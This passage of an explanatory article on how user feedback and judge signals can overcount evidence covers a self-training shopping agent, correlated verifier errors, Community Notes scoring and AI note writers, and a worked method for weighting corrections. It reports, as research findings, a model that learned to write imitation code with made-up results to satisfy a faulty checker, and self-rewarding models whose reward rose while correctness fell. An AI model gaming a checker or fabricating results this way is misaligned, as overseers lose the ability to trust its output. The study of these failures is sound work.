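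The agents that judged themselves improved quickly, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them. All nine of these runs then declined. In five separate runs that lasted a year, agents that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A year-long run that used the true outcome to judge the agent ended at 61. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline.

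*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes similar declines in models that reward their own answers. In one long run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

### Polite thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp also built a classifier that the agent could not influence. It is a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained beforehand on other people's conversations and then left unchanged. It receives the request, the user's next move and the user's words, but not what the agent did. It labels the reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and an attempt becomes a training example only if the label is approval.

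The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then introduced a more realistic simulated user, who thanked, complained, settled or left without comment. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote this user's messages. When the agent bought nothing, the user gave up about half the time, often thanking the agent warmly for trying.

The second version of the reader misclassified some of these thanks as approval. Three of its five runs were each trained on one to three such failures, fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

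The first day was especially risky. An agent that buys something on a fifth of its tasks fails to buy on about 24 out of 30, leading to roughly 12 give-ups. In a later test on recorded reactions, the second version mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval. At that rate, it would mistake about two of the first day's give-ups for approval, and the chance of at least one such mistake would be 87% if its errors were independent.

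The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It made the same mistake only 1.0% of the time, which lowers the chance of a first-day error to about 11%. Four of its five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up. The true error rate may be higher than 1.0%, because Kongsilp built this version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the messages that had caused the failure.

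### One judge making the same mistake

The errors of the model that interprets the user's reactions are unlikely to be independent. If that model is frozen and mistakes "thank you so much for trying" for praise on Monday, it will probably make the same mistake on Tuesday. Ten lessons that depend on the same misreading provide no more evidence of success than one.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this kind of dependence in an automatic checker of mathematics answers. A small model wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 problems, and the checker's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By the design-effect formula, eight verdicts gave as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems, which Xin did not separate from the checker's own error patterns.

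Adding more judges helps less than expected. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and openly available ones. A less similar judge may therefore add more independent evidence, though it can also be less accurate. Kongsilp's reader learned from labels produced by a larger Qwen3 model. That model mistook about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy messages it had written itself for approval, so using it as a second judge would often repeat the error.

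Repeated errors can also do more damage in training than scattered ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker accepted wrong answers at random, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same level. When it accepted every answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The shopping agent could enter a similar loop, in which the user politely thanks it after a failure, it draws a lesson from the thanks, and the lesson leads to more failures.

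### Customers who could not see the result

Even a system that reads reactions perfectly can choose bad lessons if the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent changes bookings and orders in a database the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer.

Before any training, the third version of the reader checked the endings of 292 conversations and found approval in 34. In 20 of those 34, the agent had failed the task. The reader had interpreted these customers correctly, because they had sincerely thanked the agent for work it had done wrongly or not at all.

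The meaning of a thank-you also depended on the task. In the retail tasks, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so approval multiplied the odds of success by about 8. In the airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval divided the odds by 5. One possible reason is that the agent was supposed to refuse some airline requests. The numbers are small, but they show why a developer shouldn't assume that thanks are equally good evidence in every task.

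During training, 80% of the conversations chosen this way as lessons were failures. Only 47 of the 232 chosen for the 1.7-billion-parameter model had succeeded, and 42 of the 212 chosen for the smaller one. The larger model's exam score fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days.

The harm to the agent's performance is harder to measure than the bad lessons themselves. The larger model ended at 4% when trained on customer reactions, but it also declined when trained on true outcomes, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, which may have narrowed what the agent could do. With customer reactions, the smaller model learned from just as high a share of failures but ended at 15%, slightly above the 13% it reached with true outcomes. There were no untrained runs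 for comparison. The clearest difference was in the larger model's airline score, which ended at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customer reactions.

### Counting by step or by attempt

In the first WebShop experiments, every step of a lesson was a separate training example. A failed attempt often used all 15 steps, while a practised success took about three, so one failure could have as much weight as five successes. If a night's lessons were eight 3-step successes and two 15-step failures, failures would make up 20% of the lessons but 56% of the training examples (30 of 54).

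Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, work out the same effect for agents whose training gives every token equal weight. If attempt i has length Lᵢ, the effective number of attempts is

(ΣL)² / ΣL²,

which is Kish's formula with length as the weight. A 15-step lesson and a 3-step lesson together count as 1.4 lessons, and the ten lessons above count as 5.6. Fan and colleagues therefore average within each attempt first, so that every attempt has equal weight.

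*DAPO* (2025) reports that weighting every answer equally reduces the influence of each token in a long answer, which makes it harder to learn from good long answers and to discourage long stretches of gibberish. *ARLArena* (2026) also finds a length bias in both methods.

How much weight a longer attempt should get depends on what the judge assessed. In WebShop, the user reacted once to the whole attempt, so a single verdict covered all 15 steps, and an error in it would affect every step. That supports counting the lesson once. If someone had checked each step separately, a longer attempt would deserve more weight.

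Kongsilp's later experiments counted each lesson once. In the first, which reused the second version of the reader, two of five runs collapsed instead of three. The agent also waited for five new lessons before training, so the effect of the new counting rule isn't clear, and a difference of one run could easily be chance. In the three runs that had collapsed earlier, 96–100% of all lessons were failures. Reweighting could hardly have prevented those collapses, because there were almost no successes to weight more heavily.

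### 97 runs under 20 conditions

Kongsilp pooled the 14-day WebShop runs to see what predicted the final score. Across the 97 runs in which the agent learned at least one lesson, those with a larger share of failed attempts among the lessons usually had lower scores on day 14. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.81.

The 97 runs come from 20 conditions, each a combination of judge, user and training method, with at most five runs per condition, so they are not independent tests. In the 25 runs that used the true outcome, no lesson was a failure and every score was between 60 and 63, so these runs are nearly the same data point repeated 25 times. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. In the 49 runs where the agent judged itself, Kongsilp found only a weak relation and concluded that the overall correlation comes mostly from differences between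 judges.

A correlation of −0.81 would still be statistically significant if the 20 condition averages were independent. But there were only four broad kinds of judge, and no correlation between four points can reach significance at the 5% level. The judges also differed in other ways. Every judge except the true outcome gave the agent a second try after a rejected attempt, and successful retries provided extra lessons and preference tuning. Runs with the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices) also started with the same tasks and user behaviour under every judge, so the runs are clustered by seed as well as by condition, like the Facebook clicks that shared both a user and an ad.

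Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Suppose a judge always accepts half of the successes and 5% of the failures. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, about 1% of its lessons are failures. If it succeeds 1% of the time, 91% of its lessons are failures, even though the judge hasn't changed. Kongsilp calls the correlation "partly circular" for this reason.

The first night is a better test because all the agents started with about the same skill. Of the 20 runs that used some version of the reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those collapsed. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one learned nothing and ended at 6.

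This result also holds within conditions. The six collapses came from three conditions with five runs each. If the collapses were shuffled at random within each condition, all six would land on runs with a failed first-night lesson less than 1% of the time. The shared seeds weaken this evidence somewhat, since the same early give-ups may have recurred in more than one condition.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real assistants. Every user was simulated, and Kongsilp decided how often the shopping user would give up politely. The models were far smaller than leading ones, which may be better at judging their own work. Pressing a "Buy" button is also easier to learn and forget than most useful skills.

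### A few clean lessons, replayed for weeks

One way to handle unreliable reactions is to discard every doubtful one. The third version of the reader came close to this, and its four surviving runs learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 in runs judged by the true outcome. Over 60 days, at most 10% of the attempts the four runs learned from were failures. Their scores still fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, when runs judged by the true outcome averaged 62.

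Filtering also changed how often each lesson was repeated. The 150 replayed examples come from about 40–50 successful lessons. New lessons replace these in two or three days at 20 lessons a day, or in about three weeks at two a day. Replaying 45 lessons on 20 nights gives the agent 900 presentations but only 45 attempts' worth of evidence. Bad lessons also persist, because ten failed attempts of 15 steps each fill the whole replay store, and an agent that has stopped buying produces no successes to replace them.

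Replay helps a model retain earlier skills, but it is unknown whether the repetition contributed to the decline. Kongsilp doubts that a scarcity of lessons alone explains the decline, because runs with the first version of the reader used even fewer lessons and kept their gains until they ended on day 14. But the later runs were also still doing well on day 14.

The lessons were also a narrow selection, because the reader accepted only 10–13% of the agent's good attempts. Many users said nothing or moved on. Checking some of the unclear attempts would add lessons without guessing what silence means. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of self-rewarding models in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully.

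Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to see whether the agent still declines. Replaying those lessons for two nights in some runs and three weeks in others would also show whether repetition makes the decline worse.

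## Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

Unlike an agent with one user, a service with many users can compare their reactions and consider who agrees as well as how many do. Agreement between people who usually disagree deserves extra weight because a shared viewpoint is unlikely to explain it.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, relies on this idea. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then uses the ratings to select the notes that everyone sees. X publishes the code, the notes and the ratings, so outsiders can examine how the system works.

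### The rating model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper that takes its title from the feature's original name, describe the model at its core. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and a not helpful one as 0. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is a constant for the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is higher for raters who call most notes helpful. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note's score is iₙ, its appeal after allowing for generous raters and shared viewpoints.

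The program infers raters' positions on the line only from their past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these positions closely match political ideology, with left-leaning raters at negative values and right-leaning raters at positive values.

The program chooses all these numbers together. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current scaling, under which it minimises

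average squared error + 0.15 × (average squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (average squared factors),

where the intercepts are μ, iᵤ and iₙ. The last two terms are penalties that keep the numbers small when there is little evidence for them. The penalty on intercepts is five times as large, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoints where it can and raises a note's score only for what viewpoints don't explain. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one.

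If every rater of a note has a factor of 0.5, their ratings can be used to estimate only the sum iₙ + 0.5fₙ. A note with broad appeal and a note that appeals to one side can then get the same ratings, and the split between iₙ and fₙ depends on the penalties. If raters at −0.5 also rate the note, their ratings give an estimate of iₙ − 0.5fₙ, which separates the two explanations.

### Two notes with twenty helpful ratings each

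The average note has about 60 ratings, so the penalty on its score has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero (0.15 × 60). Laprevotte gives the more exact figure of 8.97. The penalty on the note's viewpoint is a fifth of that, or 1.79.

Suppose that μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for every rater, so a helpful rating is 0.6 higher than expected, and keep the raters' values fixed. Note A gets ten helpful ratings from raters at +0.5 and ten from raters at −0.5. Moving the note towards one side would improve half the predictions and worsen the other half, so its viewpoint factor stays at zero and its score is

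iₙ = (20 × 0.6) / (20 + 8.97) = 0.41.

Note B gets all twenty helpful ratings from raters at +0.5. The program then minimises

20 × (0.6 − iₙ − 0.5fₙ)² + 8.97iₙ² + 1.79fₙ²,

which gives iₙ = 0.22 and fₙ = 0.56. Of the 0.6 that needs explaining, the viewpoint term absorbs 0.28, the note's score gets 0.22, and 0.10 remains unexplained. X requires a score of at least 0.40, so note A passes and note B doesn't.

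More ratings of the same kind don't rescue note B:

| Helpful ratings | Score if half come from each side | Score if three quarters come from one side | Score if all come from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

With raters at 0.5, the penalties always split one-sided support between score and viewpoint in the ratio 4 to 5, so the score can't exceed four ninths of 0.6, or about 0.27. This resembles the 1/ρ ceiling for a single cluster. The two sides don't have to support the note equally, though, because a minority from the other side is enough to show that it appeals to both. In the real system, the raters' values change along with the notes', so actual scores would differ.

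The method works only if many people rate the same items. Most chatbot answers have one reader, so there are no ratings from different people to compare. A developer could still use the method on a shared test set or a public list of complaints.

### What X requires now

In 2022 a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to count as helpful, and one at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful. Notes in between needed more ratings. The program ran twice, and before the second run it removed raters whose early verdicts had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time and those who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters.

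The 0.40 threshold still applies. Laprevotte lists a second condition, that the note's viewpoint factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which note B would also fail. Helpful ratings must also outnumber unhelpful ones by a large enough margin, and a note's status can change for two weeks before X locks it.

The main recent change is a second model, the Gaussian scorer, in use since November 2025. It can publish notes with fewer ratings after the original model has assessed them. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the original model, only 59% of the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026 met both the score and viewpoint conditions. The reconstruction is imperfect, but the original thresholds clearly no longer describe the whole system.

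According to X (2025), a note also faces a higher threshold if an unusually large number of people mark it "Incorrect" contrary to the model's predictions. As with the viewpoint factors, an objection from a likely supporter is harder to dismiss as partisan.

A helpful rating can also lower a note's score. Suppose two very generous raters, one from each side, with μ + iᵤ = 0.9, also call note A helpful. Their ratings are only 0.1 higher than expected, and the score falls to 12.2/30.97 = 0.39, which is too low. A helpful rating from someone who likes nearly everything is weak evidence, but it should not count against the note. It does here because the score is a kind of average, and Laprevotte criticises the scoring for this reason.

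### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Most evidence on accuracy concerns human-written notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, cites an evaluation by Matthew Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites Slaughter and colleagues, who found in 2025 that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

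Most proposed notes never appear, however. X published about 11% of the notes in Laprevotte's data (91,670 of 857,256), and Laprevotte reports that Meta's version published 6%. Those that do appear are often late. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours after the post, and by then most people who will see a misleading post have already seen it.

Some of the delay comes from the nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings average 0.5 higher than expected scores 0.36 with 22 ratings and 0.43 with 51, although people like it equally well in both cases. Laprevotte found about 530,000 notes that met every condition of the original model except the score. A third of them would eventually pass if later ratings resembled the earlier ones, but many stop receiving ratings within a day or two.

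Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that for five previously published notes on each of eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. Applied to past ratings, this rule added 35,945 notes. For notes that both the rule and Community Notes published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster.

Laprevotte judged the quality of the extra notes using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. Among their helpful and not helpful ratings, 85.8% were helpful for the extra notes, 86.5% for notes that X published but the rule did not, and 90.8% for all the notes that X published. X has not adopted the rule, and a replay can't show how publishing notes earlier would change later ratings.

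### AI writers and training on ratings

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that language models should write notes while only people rate them. They also proposed training the models on those ratings, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of raters would rate a note.
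2. Have the language model write a note, and predict a rating from each kind of rater.
3. Calculate the note's expected score, iₙ, from the predicted ratings.
4. Use that score as the reward, so that notes with support from both sides become more likely.

If the reward were the share of helpful ratings, notes A and B would get the same reward. With iₙ as the reward, note A gets almost twice as much as note B, so training does less to push the model toward writing for whichever side rates more often.

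X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. People still decide which notes appear, and their ratings also determine how many notes each AI can write. A writer's hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by its total notes, excluding some that few people rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This rewards AI writers for producing notes that raters like, even if nobody retrains the underlying model.

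X's own entry, the Community Writer, uses a general version of the Grok model and another, CN Grok, which had extra training on what people previously found helpful. A third, customised model predicts whether a draft will succeed, and the system discards those that seem unlikely to. Miller and colleagues describe the training only in general terms, so it is unclear how closely it follows the 2025 proposal or whether the reward uses a simulated score.

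The Community Writer's results for 2–29 June 2026 were strong:

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Notes that X showed as helpful | 52% |
| Views of those notes | 55% |
| Ratings that contributors gave | 22% |

These figures describe the whole system, including its choice of posts and its filters, so they don't measure how much training on ratings contributed. The writer's success rate was also significantly higher than that of other AI writers (p = 0.037), but a design effect of only 1.13 would make the difference non-significant. Notes about the same event can easily be correlated enough to produce a design effect that large. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% in about a year, but the Gaussian scorer was introduced during that time and may account for part of the rise.

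Li and Bakker tested a separate AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes). But the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

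In individual ratings, politically central raters scored the AI notes 8.2 percentage points higher than the human notes, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 11 points (standard errors clustered by note and rater). In a model that divided raters into three groups, the advantage was about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. These results measure how helpful people found the notes, which could differ from how accurate the notes were.

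Li and colleagues had warned about that difference. A model that trains on ratings may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. If raters on both sides are swayed by polished writing, the viewpoint term can't account for it, so polish would raise a note's score just as real quality would.

The Community Writer also acts on very few ratings. It normally waits for five, but it deletes a note after three or four if a model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This saves volunteers time, but people who would have liked the note never get to rate it, and the note's record contains only the early ratings.

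### True notes that only one side accepts

Suppose 110 people on one side call a true note helpful and 20 on the other call it unhelpful. Under the same assumptions as before, the note scores 0.12, even though 85% of its ratings are helpful. An early version of Birdwatch required 84% helpful ratings and would have published it.

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) examined 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and data on political positions in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm captured the main political division well, but they argue that requiring agreement across it leaves polarising posts with too few notes. This is a particular concern during elections, when an accurate note about a disputed result may get support from only one side.

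In the algorithm's defence, a false note that flatters one side could receive exactly the same ratings, and the algorithm has no other information about which is true. The notes it selects also seem to work for both sides. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw one were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. That supports showing those notes, but it doesn't reduce the harm of withholding others. A developer who used this method on corrections to medical answers might lose the ones that only doctors recognise as right, if doctors usually rate alike. Expert checks would be a better way to judge those corrections.

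### Raters who coordinate

The algorithm infers viewpoints from behaviour, so accounts under common control could imitate people who disagree, much as the spammers' accounts imitated unconnected users. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggest that the basic algorithm can fail badly if 5–20% of raters are biased or coordinated.

Real campaigns can be open. Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel that asked its subscribers, who numbered at least 160,000, to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another.

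X has several defences. It delays each note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and its documentation from March 2025 lists sudden bursts of ratings among the signals that can extend the delay. X also compares a promising note's score with the score from randomly sampled raters. An organiser can urge thousands of people to rate a note but can't easily choose who is in a random sample, so a large gap between the two scores is a useful warning of organised rating.

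A rule that makes one attack harder can make another easier. In Laprevotte's tests of X's system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of targeted notes without the proposed rule and 5.6% with it. But the rule raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

A few people have a large influence even without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small group supplies a disproportionate share of ratings and is much more polarised than contributors overall. One person can't add multiple ratings to a single note, but someone who rates thousands of notes affects thousands of scores and helps determine where the model places everyone else.

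### What one line of viewpoints leaves out

Two raters may disagree about politics and still make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose all twenty people who rated note A relied on one incorrect news article. The note still scores 0.41, because ten of them are on each side, but their ratings provide only as much evidence about the facts as the article does.

Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second viewpoint factor reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one factor but expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. Their result shows that one factor predicts ratings nearly as well as two, but it doesn't establish that raters are independent once the model accounts for that factor. An error that every rater shares would not produce a second factor, because it moves all the ratings in the same direction.

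A service could ask raters how they checked a note and count those who used the same source as one cluster, but raters may not remember or may not say.

AI could make shared sources more common. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. A fault in their shared design could therefore appear in many notes at once. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI. They take this as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative, but it could also mean that nobody looked for other evidence.

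Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI tools to check notes, but acknowledge that the tools might make the same errors as the AI writers. They propose having one AI criticise a note while another defends it. But if both come from the same model family as the writer, they may overlook the same fault the writer did, and raters who usually disagree would then approve the note after what looked like a thorough check.

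## What the cases share, and a procedure for counting corrections

In all eight cases, there were more signals than separate reasons to believe them. The cases differed in what the signals had in common and in which unit a developer should have counted.

| Case | Source of dependence | Unit of evidence | Overcounted signal | Remedy | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's A/A tests | The same users and items recur | User, and sometimes item | Impressions | Reweight whole users, or users and items | Yes, on real clicks and in simulations |
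| Spam filters | One organiser controls many accounts | Organiser | "Not spam" votes | Link accounts, cap each user's weight | Linking yes; caps come from practitioners' advice |
| Visible ratings | People copy earlier verdicts | Person who judged without seeing the tally | Later votes | Hide the tally from a random group | Yes, as a way to measure copying |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Users share a taste | None among the users | Approval, as a measure of quality | Outside judgements, delayed outcomes | Partly |
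| Repeated votes on a model | One user repeats a claim | User | Training examples | Limit each user's total weight | No, only the attack |
| Cursor | Shared hours, customers and outages | Customer or block of time | Reactions in one batch | Keep a random group on an old version | No published test |
| Nightly agent | One judge repeats a misreading | Attempt with a checked outcome | Steps and replayed lessons | Check outcomes, count by attempt | Checking yes, in simulation; counting unclear |
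| Community Notes | Raters share a viewpoint | Side of a political divide | Helpful ratings from one side | Require support from both sides | Yes, in daily use |

A rule such as "one vote per user" would have helped in some of these cases but not in others. Most of the successful remedies needed information that a click doesn't contain, such as which senders an account had voted for or whether a purchase had matched the request. A developer who stores only the answer and the click can't apply these remedies later.

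### Ten steps from a log to a decision

The procedure below combines the remedies. None of the eight cases tested all ten steps together.

1. State the behavioural change in question, and set aside corrections that concern something else. Proposed.
2. Record the user, organisation, session, prompt, time and model version for each correction, along with any earlier feedback the user could see. Proposed as a set, although several of the cases relied on parts of it.
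3. Collapse copies, including those from several accounts under common control. Tested on spam votes, but not on feedback for language models.
4. Summarise the remaining corrections for each user. Tested on Facebook's clicks, where treating the user as the unit gave about the right number of false positives.
5. Estimate ρ for each kind of cluster. Tested, where there are enough clusters to compare.
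6. Weight clusters by their precision. Standard in statistics, but only proposed for corrections.
7. Report n_eff for a range of values of ρ. Proposed for corrections; Lee did it for votes between models.
8. Check for shared bias by asking randomly chosen users for ratings. Proposed for retraining, though survey researchers have long sampled this way.
9. Require support from several independent clusters. Tested in one form by Community Notes.
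10. Release the change to randomly chosen users first, and compare them with the rest. Tested, and routine at large companies.

### One log, three answers

Suppose the developer of a chat assistant has 12,000 corrections about the length of its answers, each asking for either shorter or longer ones:

| Source | Corrections | Share asking for shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| One company's automated integration, which rejects any answer too long for its display | 6,000 | 100% |
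| 2,000 users who had seen a viral post mocking long answers, with two identical corrections each | 4,000 | 90% |
| 2,000 unconnected users, with one correction each | 2,000 | 45% |

Overall, 87.5% ask for shorter answers, and a naive 95% interval reaches only 0.6 percentage points either way.

The first step is to say what the developer would change. Here the developer is deciding whether to shorten answers for everyone. If the change were only for the company with the integration, that company's first ten rejections would have been enough to settle the question.

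Many corrections don't apply to all users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to classify whether critical feedback from real conversations should apply to all future users with the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of the feedback that way. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then complained that it should have been vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's classifications in a sample of 165.

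If all 12,000 corrections pass this step, the next task is to work out how much each group is worth. The integration applies one fixed rule, so its corrections have ρ = 1 and an effective sample size of 1. The viral users' second corrections add nothing to their first. If ρ between these users is 0.05, the whole group is worth

2,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.05) = 19.8

independent corrections. The unconnected users are worth 2,000.

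Let w be a group's share of the total weight and n its effective sample size. If the groups' errors are independent of one another, the weighted average has variance σ² × Σ(w²/n). Giving every correction equal weight means that the three groups get 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total, so

n_eff = 1 / [(1/2)²/1 + (1/3)²/19.8 + (1/6)²/2,000] = 3.9.

Almost all of the variance comes from the integration, because half of the average depends on one company's display.

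The variance is smallest when each group's weight is proportional to its effective sample size, which is what precision weighting means. The effective sample sizes then simply add up:

n_eff = 1 + 19.8 + 2,000 ≈ 2,020.

Counting every user once, with the integration as a single user, falls between the two:

| What gets equal weight | Share asking for shorter answers | n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| Each correction | 87.5% | 3.9 |
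| Each user | 67.5% | 78.5 |
| Each independent correction (precision weighting) | 45.5% | about 2,020 |

The three methods lead to different decisions and different levels of certainty. With precision weighting, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 48%, so most of the evidence favours longer answers.

### When the groups want different things

Adding the groups to get 2,020 is valid only if all three estimate the same quantity and their individual corrections are equally noisy. The first condition looks false in this log, because the viral users differ from the unconnected ones by 45 points, and a group that counts as 19.8 corrections has a standard error of at most about 11 points. The post probably attracted people who already disliked long answers.

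Precision weighting handles this badly in principle, because it chooses weights that minimise the variance without asking whom the groups represent. A better choice is to weight each group by its share of the people who will use the new model. If a tenth of all users resemble those the post attracted and the rest resemble the unconnected ones, the estimate is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 45% = 49.5%.

The log has an effective sample size of about 1,100, and its interval extends three percentage points either way. The result is then inconclusive, so the developer has no good reason to change the default.

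Ordinary preference tuning makes the same assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 review by statisticians, points out that the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one underlying preference. Real users' preferences differ. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated users' tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). For someone with average tastes, an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical answer without one 54% of the time, yet an estimated 42% of users prefer the answer without the table.

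### Estimating ρ

The usual method splits the variance of the corrections into a part between clusters and a part within them. Suppose 400 users send five corrections each, coded 1 for "shorter" and 0 for "longer", and the variance within users is 0.20. If users didn't really differ, their averages would still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.20/5 = 0.04. If the averages actually have a variance of 0.08, the extra 0.04 reflects real differences between users, and

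ρ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20) = 0.17.

The same figures give the weight for a user with m corrections, which is m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. One correction has a weight of 1, five together have a weight of 3, and twenty have 4.8. The total never exceeds 6, however many corrections the user makes. This limits each user's influence, as a cap on reports would, but the limit is calculated from the log.

They also show how far to trust one person's average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, pulls each rater's estimate towards the average of all raters, with a weight of

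between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + variance of that rater's own estimate)

on the rater's own data. For a user with five corrections this is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04), or one half. If all five ask for shorter answers and the general average is 40%, the estimate for that user is 70%. On ratings from 1,394 people, Raj adjusted a reward model's scores to each rater in this way and predicted their ratings with 8.6% less error than one shared adjustment gave. Separate adjustments without any pulling towards the average already achieved 7.0%, so most of the gain came from treating raters as different people. The adjustment also leaves the ranking of any two answers for one person almost always unchanged, so it helps mainly where the size of a score matters.

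Estimates of ρ are unreliable when there are few clusters, and can be negative. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets negative values to zero and checks that ρ falls to about zero when the same data are sorted into random clusters. The paper compares pairs of models on test questions grouped by subject. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because the difference between those two models came mostly from particular subjects. A developer who used the median for that pair would have overstated the evidence by a factor of about 17.

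The viral post is a harder case because its users form a single cluster. The figure of 0.05 is a guess unless the developer has records from several such posts to compare.

### What researchers have measured

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, writing about raters under shared strain, said that nobody had directly measured ρ among people who rate answers for preference tuning. Researchers have measured other kinds of dependence in AI feedback, two of which are directly relevant to repeated votes.

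In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. In 12 of 18 analyses, the estimated variance in votes was greater between readers than between pairs. The median variances imply a ρ of roughly 0.1 for votes by the same reader, on the scale of the statistical model. For overall preference, votes on the same pair had a correlation of only 0.03.

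The choice of cluster changed the conclusion. Readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 votes at one setting and 62.9% at another. Resampling only the pairs put GPT-5 ahead in at least 99.9% of resamples. Allowing for differences between readers as well gave 95% intervals of 43% to 78% and 46% to 81%, both of which include 50%. Treating the votes as independent would have given an interval of only eight points either side of the 60%, so the 140 votes carried about as much information as 32 independent ones.

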